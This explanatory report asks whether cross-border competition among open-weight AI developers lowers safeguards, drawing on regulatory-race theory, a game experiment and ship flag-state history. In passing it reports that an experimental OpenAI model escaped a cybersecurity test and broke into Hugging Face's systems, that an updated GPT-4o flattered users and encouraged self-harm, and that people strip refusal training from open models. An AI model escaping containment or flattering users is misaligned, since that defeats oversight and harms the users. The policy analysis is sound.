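# Is competition among open AI models from different countries driving a race to the bottom on safeguards?

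## What would a race to the bottom among open models be?

An open-weight AI model, or open model, is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter it. Competing companies in China, the United States and Europe release such models under different laws and with different safety practices. One worry is that this competition could become a race to the bottom, in which each company weakens its safeguards because others have done so or may do so, leaving everyone worse off. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing serious harm, including testing before release, refusals and monitoring.

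### Open weights, and why nobody can take them back

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's response to an input. A company can keep the weights private and let customers send requests to its own computers, or it can publish them and hand over the model itself. People often call published models "open source", but they usually don't meet the standard definition of open-source AI. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the definition asks for.

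Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers inspect it and lets a hospital or a bank run it without sending private data to anyone. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) points out that a company can publish a closed model's weights at any time and can never take them back afterward.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. The other release, gpt-oss-120b, is an open model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. If it had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have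 posted a corrected version but could not have changed the copies already on other people's machines.

Licence terms give developers little control over how their open models are used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence forbade it.

All this makes a race more harmful. A developer that regrets a lax standard can tighten it for the next model, but the models it published under the old standard stay in circulation.

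### Three kinds of safeguard

Before publishing a model, a developer can measure what it is able to do in dangerous areas such as biology and hacking, then decide whether to publish it, hold it back, or widen access in steps. Since anyone can retrain an open model, a serious test has to cover altered versions too. For *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models. The retrained model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level for biological risk. Thinking Machines Lab, an American startup, suggests in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that developers could widen access in steps by first offering a model through a monitored service or giving it early to vetted defenders.

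Model-level safeguards are built into the weights, so they come with the download. The most familiar is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Users can remove refusals by training the model further, and even retraining on harmless data can weaken them by accident. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and they expect protective techniques, at best, to make removal onerous. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues interpret the research as showing that this filtering lasts better when it removes a whole scientific domain, and that it does little to make refusals durable.

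Whoever hosts a model runs the system-level safeguards, which include filters on requests and answers, identity checks and account monitoring. People who download a model don't get these safeguards with it. They can still matter for open models, because the largest ones take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and retrain, as Tse and colleagues note. Many users will therefore presumably reach them through the servers of a company, which can choose to filter and monitor. A well-funded group that runs a model on its own hardware avoids these safeguards.

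A race would therefore probably do the most damage to testing and release decisions. For an open model, these are the only safeguards that the developer fully controls and that users cannot remove later. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the fact that a release cannot be reversed. Refusal rates are easier to measure, but they show little about what a determined misuser could do with the weights.

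### Who releases open models

Most of the capable open models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, though American companies released several in the second half of 2026.

In China:

- Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models, including GLM 5.3.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, published Kimi K3 in July 2026 and then Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the state newspaper People's Daily, in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), calls the largest open model in the world.
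- DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, shocked investors in early 2025 with the capability and efficiency of its R1 model, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) recount in *Beyond DeepSeek*; its newer models include V4.1-Flash.
- Alibaba, the technology conglomerate, makes the Qwen family. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), users had built more variants of Alibaba's models by March than of Google's and Meta's combined.

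In the United States:

- Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026), in *Introducing Amazon Ergo*, says customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data.
- Thinking Machines Lab released its first open model in July, a system of 975 billion parameters that it describes in *Inkling* (2026).
- Nvidia, the chipmaker, makes the Nemotron models. Nemotron 3 Ultra came last of the eight open models on every test in Amazon's comparison.
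- OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed, but it published the gpt-oss family in August 2025.
- Meta and the startup Reflection AI released Muse Spark Open and Beam a day apart in October.

In Europe:

- Mistral, a French company, makes Mistral Large 4, which scored 39 on Amazon's in-house software engineering test, against 65 for Ergo and 59 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

These companies compete across borders. Reflection pitched Beam against the Chinese models that many American firms have adopted to save money, as Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. Amazon advertised Ergo as faster and cheaper than Kimi K3.1 Pro. But competition on price and speed is ordinary and does not by itself show that safeguards suffer.

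### Three claims that people run together

People who describe a race to the bottom usually claim that the safeguards on open models are weak, that they are getting weaker, and that competition between countries is the cause.

Evidence from a single point in time can show that safeguards are weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that developers' approaches to reducing risk vary widely. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published only a framework for filtering inputs, and that Meta had released its most advanced open models with no public assessment against its own safety framework. Findings like these show that some developers did little, but not whether they had previously done more.

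Showing that safeguards have declined requires the same measurement at two dates. Danger can also rise while safeguards hold steady. If a new model refuses the same share of dangerous requests as its predecessor but is far more capable, each failure could do more harm. Much of the alarm about open models may therefore be about capability. There is also some evidence that safeguards are not simply declining. Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, wrote the 2026 risk framework of Tse and colleagues together with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. The framework doesn't show that Z.ai follows it, but it does give others a standard to hold the company to.

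The claim about cause is the hardest to establish, because it concerns what developers would have done without foreign rivals. Even if only one company published weights, with no rivals to match, its safeguards would be weak because users could still strip the refusals from its models and run them without any filter.

Real cases, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, are harder to classify. Three days after unveiling the model, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights would let other organisations host the model on their own machines. On this account, a shortage of computing power largely explains why Moonshot gave up control over how people use K3. Krywko adds that openness helps the company compete with American systems, but this is rivalry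 for customers, and the loss of control is a side effect. In a race to the bottom as defined above, Moonshot would have to be lowering a standard because a competitor had lowered its own, or might.

The claim that competitive pressure crosses borders also needs evidence. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how the success of freely licensed open models pressured other developers to open theirs. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been among the loudest advocates of closed models in China, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025. Some of that pressure plausibly came from other Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and that part would have existed without foreign competition.

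### How rivalry could lower safeguards

If rivalry does weaken safeguards, it has to work through somebody's decisions. There are three obvious candidates: developers, users and governments.

Developers may match their rivals, usually by the marginal-risk argument that a release is acceptable because comparable models are already available. Thinking Machines Lab judged Inkling primarily by whether its weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The argument has merit, since withholding a model that adds no danger protects nobody. The company did not treat it as sufficient, and also ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and retrained the model to look for worst cases.

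The problem is that the baseline moves, because each release becomes part of it. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer accepts a release that adds at most 5 per cent to the risk from models already out. After ten releases, the risk could grow by 63 per cent (1.05 to the tenth power is about 1.63), even though every developer has kept to its rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this kind of accumulation. The least careful developer can also set the baseline for the rest. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open.

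Users may switch to less guarded models, and developers may then loosen their safeguards to win them back. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes one such switch. In summer 2026 an experimental OpenAI model escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open model. The American companies lost a user because of their safeguards, but that user was doing legitimate work in response to an attack on its own systems. A developer who wanted to keep such users could check who they are and give them wider access, without weakening refusals for everybody.

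Governments may relax their rules, or decline to adopt new ones, because they fear losing the market to foreign developers. Hedlin argues that an American ban on open models would be a big mistake because it would cede the market to China. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. But Hedlin also wants the government to promise large payments to American developers whose open models meet set criteria for performance and safety, which would use the same rivalry to raise standards.

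| Channel | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers match rivals | A developer drops a test, or publishes a model it would earlier have withheld, and points to a foreign model as the reason | Developers keep or add tests while less careful foreign rivals gain ground, or hold back a model although a comparable one is already out |
| Users switch | Users choose a foreign model because it refuses less, and the developers who lose them loosen their own safeguards | Users choose on price, capability or control of their data, or buyers ask for more safety testing |
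| Governments relax rules | Officials repeal, delay or reject a rule and give foreign open models as the reason | Governments add rules despite the competition, or loosen them for domestic reasons |

Some of this evidence will be hard to get. A company has little reason to announce that it skipped a test because a competitor did, and it may cite a foreign rival to excuse a decision it had already made to save money. Dates help only a little, because a company that expects a rival's release may cut safeguards before it happens. Official statements are also weak evidence, because competition with China is a convenient argument for anyone in Washington who already opposed a rule. Better evidence will be a change in what a developer or government did, along with some sign that it would have acted differently without the foreign models.

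## When does competition between jurisdictions lower standards, and when does it raise them?

Economists and lawyers have argued about competition between governments since the 1950s, mostly in the context of towns, American states and pollution. They disagree less than they seem to. Whether competition raises or lowers standards depends largely on who suffers when a standard falls.

### A game between two jurisdictions

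Suppose two jurisdictions, A and B, regulate an industry strictly, and either can loosen its rules. If only one does, it attracts activity worth g = 10 from the other. Each jurisdiction that loosens its rules also causes harm of H = 40. A and B each bear a share s = 0.2 of that harm, which is 8, and the rest of the world bears the remaining 24.

If A loosens alone, it gains 10 in activity and suffers 8 in harm, for a net gain of 2. B loses 10 in activity and also suffers 8 in harm, for a net loss of 18. If both loosen, neither has an advantage, so no activity moves, but the total harm doubles to 80 and each bears 16.

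| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| A stays strict | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −18, B: 2 |
| A loosens | A: 2, B: −18 | A: −16, B: −16 |

If B stays strict, A gets 2 by loosening and 0 by staying strict. If B loosens, A gets −16 by loosening and −18 by staying strict. A does better by loosening whatever B does (in game theory, loosening "dominates"), and the same is true for B. So both loosen, and each ends up 16 worse off than at the start. This is a pure race to the bottom, and it can happen even if nobody is careless or mistaken about the harm.

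In this game, a jurisdiction's net gain from loosening is g − sH, whatever the other one does. This is positive when s is below g/H, which is 10/40, or 0.25. If s were 0.3, a jurisdiction that loosened alone would gain 10 and suffer 12. Staying strict would then be the better choice whatever the other did, and there would be no race, even though the industry would be just as willing to move.

When s is very low, A and B have little reason to negotiate a return to strict rules. At s = 0.01, both loosen their rules and each suffers only 0.8, because almost all the harm falls on outsiders. At s = 0.2, each would gain 16 from a treaty that restored the strict rules, so they might well sign one.

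The example assumes that harm adds up, so that two lax jurisdictions do twice the damage of one. This may be wrong for open models, since anyone in the world can download the first dangerous one. Suppose instead that the second jurisdiction to loosen adds no harm, and take s = 0.3, where staying strict was the better choice before. If B stays strict, A still prefers to stay strict. But if B has already loosened, A suffers 12 in harm regardless, and staying strict would also lose it 10 in activity. So a jurisdiction that would never loosen first will loosen once another has. This is the marginal-risk argument applied to governments, and it means that one lax jurisdiction could be enough to lead the others to loosen. But both would stay strict if each were confident that the other would.

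### The case that competition does no harm

Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that when towns compete for residents, people reveal which public services they want by choosing where to live. Economists had concluded that no market could set the right level of these services, because people have a reason to understate how much they want a park and let others pay for it. In Tiebout's account, a family leaving for the suburbs compares schools, beaches, police and taxes, then picks the town that suits it best. If there are enough towns, people end up in ones that offer roughly what they want. On this view, a low standard may simply reflect what residents prefer.

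Tiebout's argument depends on seven assumptions. People move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so that jobs don't tie them down. Each town has an ideal size, and towns below that size try to attract newcomers. Finally, nothing one town does helps or hurts its neighbours. In Tiebout's examples of how this last assumption can fail, a town benefits if a neighbour sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease, and suffers if a neighbour has poor policing. Where such effects are large enough, he accepted that towns might need to combine some services.

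*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) models a similar competition for firms. Local officials in the model set a tax rate on capital and a standard for environmental quality. More capital raises wages, so officials want to attract it, but residents also have to live with the pollution. If the residents are all workers with the same interests, majority voting gives the best result for society. The jurisdiction charges firms only for the public services they use, and it tightens the environmental standard until a little more cleanliness would cost residents more in wages than it is worth to them.

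In this model, residents bear all the harm from their own jurisdiction's pollution. With the numbers from the game, such a jurisdiction would gain 10 by loosening its standards and suffer 40 in harm, so it would have no reason to race to the bottom.

The legal scholar Richard Revesz drew a political conclusion from this work in 1992, when many people were citing the race to the bottom as a reason for federal environmental law. *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) restates his argument that a state competing for a factory is selling the right to locate there, and that competition between sellers is usually good. Revesz grants that states may sometimes behave strategically and regulate too little, as when a firm with market power extracts a lax standard. But he considers it equally plausible that they will regulate too much, as when a state uses its own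 market power to impose an excessively strict standard on a firm.

Revesz also doubts that a national standard would end a race to the bottom, even if such a race existed, because states could still compete through their other rules or their taxes. This seems right for open models too, since governments that agreed on testing before release could still compete for developers with subsidies or weaker liability.

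Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, calls the models in which competition is benign restrictive. They assume that governments are too small to affect the national market for capital, don't act strategically toward their neighbours, and can tax residents and firms for the services each receives. If a government can only raise money by taxing capital, it loses funding for public services whenever a firm leaves, so it has a reason to tolerate pollution to keep firms. Large jurisdictions that react to one another can also use lax rules to gain an advantage. China, the United States and the European Union are large, and they watch one another closely.

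Harm that crosses borders is a bigger problem for the benign view, as Revesz concedes. A state that sends its pollution next door keeps the jobs and tax revenue while its neighbor bears the harm. Revesz calls this a compelling reason for federal regulation wherever states can't easily bargain with each other. Badly designed rules can make the problem worse. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set standards for the air in each place, which a state could meet by getting its factories and power plants to build taller smokestacks that sent the pollution farther away. The United States had two smokestacks taller than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985.

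Oates sorts environmental problems by how far the harm travels. Drinking water is an almost purely local problem, so local governments can set their own standards. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, so Oates thinks problems of this kind need a global solution. Most pollution falls between these extremes.

Misuse of open models seems more like carbon dioxide emissions than polluted drinking water, because the harm can easily cross borders. Someone in Brazil can download a model from Hangzhou as easily as someone in Hangzhou can, so the place of release does little to predict where the damage will occur. The theory that competition between jurisdictions is benign is therefore a poor guide to the most serious risks. It may still be a reasonable guide to matters on which countries have different tastes, such as how a chatbot should talk about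 religion.

A falling standard isn't always a bad outcome, however, because some rules are too strict to begin with. The refusals that drove Hugging Face to a Chinese model, for example, were arguably too strict. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, distinguishes lower standards from bad outcomes, but argues against Revesz that competition between states would probably cause significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum environmental standards.

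### How a strict market can pull standards up

When California adopted strict limits on car emissions, other states tightened theirs to match. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, and argued in his 1995 book *Trading Up* that trade can spread strict rules between countries as well. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) reports that nearly every scholar who has examined the popular belief that global competition lowers standards disputes it.

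A large market with strict rules can raise standards elsewhere because companies want access to its customers. A carmaker that wants to sell in a market with strict emissions rules has to build a car that meets them. If building one version is cheaper than building two, it will sell the cleaner car everywhere. It then has a reason to lobby for the same rules at home, where its competitors may still be selling cheaper, dirtier cars.

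It is harder to show that selling to strict markets often raises standards. Perkins and Neumayer, in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders*, point out that earlier large statistical studies used only data combined across places and industries, which makes it difficult to tell whether selling a particular product to a strict market raises that product's standards.

Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the European Union now does what California did, but for much of the world and without needing other governments to cooperate. Firms may simply apply EU rules everywhere, or foreign governments may copy the rules into their own law. In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions that must all hold before a jurisdiction has this kind of power:

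1. Its consumer market is so large that few global firms can afford to stay out of it.
2. It has built institutions capable of turning the size of its market into regulatory influence.
3. It has the political will to write strict rules.
4. It regulates something that can't move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can leave. Bradford uses this to explain why the EU, which focused on consumer markets and the environment, gained more influence than the United States, which focused on finance.
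5. Firms prefer to follow one standard everywhere instead of taking advantage of weaker rules elsewhere. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

A firm may find it hard to follow different standards in different countries for several reasons. Some are legal, since two global companies can't merge in one country and remain separate in another. Others are technical, as when a company can't easily separate its handling of European data from its handling of other data. Running two versions may also cost too much, or a firm may not want some customers to learn that it protects others better.

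In the game, a strict outside market would work by reducing what a jurisdiction gains from loosening its rules. A loosens because it gains 10 from the firms it attracts and suffers only 8 in harm. If a third market refused those firms' products, and the lost sales cut A's gain by more than 2, A would no longer benefit from loosening. The outside market only has to offset the part of A's gain that exceeds the harm A itself suffers.

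The Brussels effect looks more promising for testing open models than for filtering them. System-level safeguards such as filters are easy to limit to one market, because a developer can filter its hosted service for European customers and publish the unfiltered weights for everyone. A developer could also train a cautious version for one market, but users there could download the other version. Testing is much harder to limit to one market. Once a developer has tested a set of weights to satisfy one government, it has the results for every market, although it can still release a risky model where nobody objects.

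Bradford thinks that when all five conditions hold, the stricter regulator's rules prevail. Rules can also converge somewhere between the strictest and the loosest. *The Race to the Middle*, a law review article about American states, attributes such convergence partly to companies' demand for familiar rules and to the advantages of compatible rules across borders. States with mainstream rules also run less risk of federal intervention. This kind of competition could raise standards in the most careless jurisdictions while discouraging any jurisdiction from setting much stricter standards than the rest.

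### How often races happen

In theory, competition between jurisdictions can either lower or raise standards, so the historical record matters. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour law, environmental protection, corporate governance, and banking and finance. They argue that a race can occur only if firms move across borders because of differences in regulation and governments shape their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions hold only rarely.

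Much more often, politics within each jurisdiction produced a patchwork of rules, which resembled the sorting that Tiebout described. Where rules did become more alike, it was usually because governments had deliberately harmonised them or imitated one another.

The survey grew out of an exchange at a 2008 conference, which Lamoreaux recalls in *Antitrust Regulation*. Barney Frank, a congressman who helped draft the Dodd-Frank financial reforms, described how effectively businesses fought new rules by claiming that the costs would force them to move. Lamoreaux asked whether Congress could assess such threats, and Frank said lawmakers needed scholars' help with that sort of question. When Carruthers and Lamoreaux looked, they were surprised by how few real cases they found. They also concluded that accounts of the most famous one, New Jersey's competition for company charters from 1889, were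 overstated.

This is good evidence against assuming that a race is under way whenever an industry complains about foreign competition. But the survey counts cases in which governments changed their rules because firms might leave, and it is harder to find cases in which the same concern kept anyone from introducing a bill. Also, a good part of the harm from a dangerous workplace or a dirty factory falls on people who live nearby and vote there. The game predicts few races in such cases, because s is high. So the survey may be weaker evidence about products that mostly harm foreigners.

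### When the racers are developers

Developers can race too, and a company probably bears an even smaller share of the harm than a country does. It faces lawsuits, fines and lost reputation, but most of the damage from a misused model falls on other people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) says race dynamics amplify every other AI risk, because competition pressures developers to deploy systems before anyone has tested them adequately.

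*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) groups it with models in which the advantage of moving first can make unsafe development attractive to each developer, even when it makes harm more likely. The reasoning resembles that for competing jurisdictions, except that developers compete to win the race rather than to attract activity that can move elsewhere. But such models only show what follows from their assumptions about incentives, which may not match how people actually behave.

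Fernández Domingos and Han tested that by pairing up 340 people recruited online and asking each to play a company racing a competitor for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe development also paid more immediately. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose safe development and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6.

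The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. However, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk was higher the more often they had played unsafe, and for someone who had done so in every round it was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

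Two players who always play safe for nine rounds, the expected length of the game, tie and earn 59 units each. Under the rules that the participants read, two players who always play unsafe can expect about 61 units each if the maximum risk is 10 per cent, but only 27 if it is 60 per cent and 7 if it is 90 per cent. So mutual recklessness made both players worse off only in the two riskier groups, which are the ones that resemble a race to the bottom.

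From the second round on, participants played unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but this did not happen. Participants' appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play either.

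In analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, participants tended to follow their rivals. If a participant had just played safe and was roughly level in the race, the odds that they would play unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just played unsafe. When both had just played safe, the player who was behind was more likely to play unsafe next.

The result about falling behind is fragile. It was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version that assumes a player's position matters equally in every situation, the players who were ahead chose unsafe slightly more often, if anything. The evidence that players copy their rivals is better but also uncertain. In an analysis that gives each pair its own baseline, the 1.8 falls to about 1.3 and is not quite significant (p = 0.057).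 Some of the apparent copying may exist only because certain pairs were more reckless throughout.

The experiment also can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to rivalry, because every participant had a rival. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas real developers can pass much of the harm on to others, which presumably makes risks more tempting.

If people do follow their rivals, what they can see their rivals doing matters a lot. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated how different strategies would spread through a population. When the maximum risk was 90 per cent and players reliably imitated whatever earned most, the most successful strategy was to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. This can keep both sides safe, but only if each can see what the other did. The participants saw their rival's choice after every round. A developer can see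 that a foreign competitor has released a model, but often can't see whether the competitor tested it properly first.

### Six conditions

Taken together, the theories and the historical record suggest six things to check in any particular case.

| Condition | Standards tend to fall when | Standards tend to hold or rise when |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of exit | Firms can switch jurisdictions cheaply, perhaps only on paper | Moving means giving up staff, suppliers or customers |
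| Who bears the harm | Most of it falls on outsiders | Most of it falls on the lenient jurisdiction's own residents |
| What the lenient jurisdiction earns | Fees, jobs or influence outweigh its share of the harm | It earns little, or has a valuable reputation to lose |
| Whether buyers can see quality | Buyers can't distinguish careful products from careless ones | Buyers can tell, and prefer the careful ones |
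| Whether a gatekeeper exists | Nobody can refuse entry to a product that fails the standard | A market, port or platform can refuse it, wherever it comes from |
| Whether a firm can comply in one market only | Keeping a lower standard elsewhere is cheap | One standard for every market is cheaper, or unavoidable |

Nobody has worked out how much each condition matters, and one can offset another. For example, when shipowners can easily switch to a lenient flag, standards suffer less if their ships must still pass inspection in the ports where they trade.

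Making safeguards easier to compare raises standards only if buyers care about the harms those safeguards prevent. A hospital that can compare how well two models protect patient data will probably choose the better one. But refusals mostly protect people other than the user, and the user may see them as a defect, so better information about refusals could lower standards.

A factory owner who wants laxer rules has to move the factory, which is expensive and may help explain why Carruthers and Lamoreaux found so few races. An open-model developer can also lose users to a foreign competitor without anyone relocating, because switching may take no more than a download. If governments fear losing users in this way, the fact that few firms move is less reassuring for open models than for factories.

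## What happened to ship safety when owners could choose their flag?

A shipowner can put a ship under another country's law by filing papers and paying a fee, without moving the ship, the crew or the head office. Owners have done this on a huge scale for decades, so shipping is a good case for studying what happens to standards when companies can very easily leave a country's rules.

### How a ship gets a nationality

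No state governs the high seas, so every merchant ship must register in a country, known as its flag state. *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) explains that the flag determines which country's safety, labour and environmental rules apply on board. International law calls for a "genuine link" between the ship and its flag state, which is supposed to exercise real control over the ship. Lawyers disagree about what this requires. Many flag states leave the technical surveys to classification societies, which are private organisations that check ships against set standards.

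A Greek company's ship used to fly the Greek flag almost automatically. Open registries accept ships from foreign owners, so the company can register its ship in Liberia even if nobody on board is Liberian and the ship will never go there. Liberia collects a fee, and the owner may get lower taxes, lighter rules and some secrecy. Critics call this flying a "flag of convenience". Private companies in the United States run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries.

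In January 2025, Liberia had 17.4 per cent of the world fleet's carrying capacity, Panama 15.2 per cent and the Marshall Islands 12.5 per cent, according to figures charted in Voronoi's *The Maritime Giants*. *Maritime and other transport*, from the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, puts the combined share of these three plus Singapore and Hong Kong at 58 per cent, in data updated in June 2026.

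On Vuillemey's broader definition, open registries' share of world tonnage rose from 42 per cent in 1980 to 75 per cent in 2019. For container ships, the share rose from 20 to 82 per cent.

### Why standards fell

Most of the six conditions for a race to the bottom were in place by the 1960s. Changing flags was cheap, and a registry's income grew with the number of ships it registered. When those ships spilled oil, it was usually on another country's coast. According to Seafarers' Rights International's *History and role of the Flag State*, registries competed briskly to offer the lowest fees and the greatest freedoms, and standards under many of these flags were lax, especially for crews.

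Vuillemey tracked 1,715 large merchant ships month by month, from construction until they were scrapped or lost at sea between 2000 and 2019. A given ship under a given owner was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to fly a flag of convenience in the 2010s than before 1990. So owners were switching flags on ships they already had, although this explains only part of the growth in flags of convenience. They switched more often when freight rates were low and they needed to cut costs. They also seemed to switch more in the three months after losing another ship at sea, but that result is weak and disappears under a broader definition of a flag of convenience. When a ship changed flags, the new flag country had usually ratified fewer maritime conventions than the previous one.

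Carlisle, in *Second Registers*, counts eleven countries that set up a second registry between 1984 and 1998 in response to losing ships to flags of convenience. A second registry lets a country offer shipowners easier terms without changing the rules of its main registry. Owners moved their ships and governments responded, so shipping met both conditions for a race that Carruthers and Lamoreaux rarely found.

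Crews suffered much of the harm. *Globalisation and de-regulation in the maritime industry* (Alderton and Winchester, 2002) describes how owners used these flags to hire cheaper seafarers from developing countries. The paper also presents an index of each flag state's capacity to maintain and enforce rules for its ships. This capacity is a particular worry with new registries, which have no reputation to protect and little to offer owners except low fees and leniency.

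Port inspections show how much ship safety differs by flag today. The table gives results for 2023 to 2025 from the Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), the annual report of a group of mostly European port authorities. A detention means inspectors found faults serious enough to hold the ship in port.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
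| United Kingdom | 696 | 19 | 2.7% |
| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

The three giant open registries do somewhat worse than the traditional maritime countries, but the really bad records belong to small registries.

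These rates reflect the condition of the ships as much as the quality of the flags, because owners of badly kept ships look for lenient registries. *Do Port State Control inspections influence flag- and class-hopping phenomena in shipping?* used inspection records for 7,500 vessels and found that those in worse condition were more likely to change both flag and classification society. A well-run ship would not deteriorate just because its owner registered it in Cameroon, but a flag state that did its job would turn bad ships away or make their owners repair them.

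There is less evidence on actual losses. Vuillemey says the spread of flags of convenience has left the world with older and riskier ships that are more likely to sink. Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (*Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, 2010) cite research suggesting a link between blacklisted flags and accidents, but caution that the accident data are poor.

### Ports begin to inspect

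In 1967 the Torrey Canyon, a tanker flying the Liberian flag, hit rocks off Cornwall and polluted the English and French coasts. MarineLink says the disaster led to the main international convention on pollution from ships. But Vuillemey suggests that the big spills of the 1960s and 1970s also led many tanker owners to move to flags of convenience early. By 1980 about half of the world's tanker tonnage was under such flags, compared with a fifth of container ships. So the first effect of the disasters may have been to drive more owners to these flags, presumably because they now had more liability to escape.

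In March 1978, eight North Sea states agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports. The same month, another Liberian-flagged tanker, the Amoco Cadiz, broke up off Brittany. The resulting anger pushed European governments toward a broader agreement, the 1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which now has 27 active members, including Canada. Russia has been suspended since 2022. Other regions copied the arrangement, and Mejia and colleagues note that by 2010 such agreements covered almost every maritime country.

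France cannot change Liberian law, but port state control lets it inspect a Liberian ship in Le Havre for compliance with international conventions and hold the ship there until any violations are fixed. France doesn't need Liberia's consent, and the owner can't avoid inspection by moving the ship to Panama's registry. AI models don't have to pass through a port, though a hosting site or cloud provider might serve as a similar checkpoint.

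### How a bad flag became expensive

Inspection by itself punishes bad ships. The Paris MoU went further and made a bad flag costly even for owners whose ships were sound. It works roughly like this:

1. Inspectors board ships and detain the dangerous ones. In 2025 they carried out 16,474 inspections and detained ships 688 times. Detentions worldwide cost an average of 5.6 days each, according to RightShip's *The Inspection Iceberg*.
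2. The Paris MoU adds up each flag's detentions over three years and publishes the flag's name on a white, grey or black list.
3. The list feeds into a risk profile for every ship, alongside its age, type, operator and past faults. Inspectors concentrate on ships with bad profiles, so a ship under a blacklisted flag attracts more attention however well its owner maintains it.
4. A ship that collects several detentions, or sails off without making the repairs, can lose access to every port in the region.
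5. Owners with good ships therefore have a reason to leave a blacklisted flag, and they take their fees with them. To keep them, the registry has to get rid of its worst ships.

The lists rest on a simple statistical test. The Paris MoU treats a detention rate of 7 per cent as acceptable and then allows for luck. If inspectors have boarded a flag's ships N times in three years, and p is 0.07, the flag goes on the black list when its detentions exceed

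Np + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(Np(1 − p)).

For Cameroon, N is 138, so about 10 detentions would be acceptable and the limit is 15, but it had 44. To get on the white list, a flag must stay below a similar limit with the last two terms subtracted. For Liberia that limit is 408, and it had 276. The standard is not very demanding, since Panama makes the white list with a detention rate of 5.9 per cent when the average is only about 4 per cent. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections don't appear on the lists.

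As a rough estimate, a ship with Cameroon's detention rate loses about 1.8 days per inspection, compared with 0.07 days for one with Norway's rate, if every detention lasts the worldwide average of 5.6 days. An owner with a sound ship would lose less than 1.8 days under Cameroon's flag, but would still face the extra inspections.

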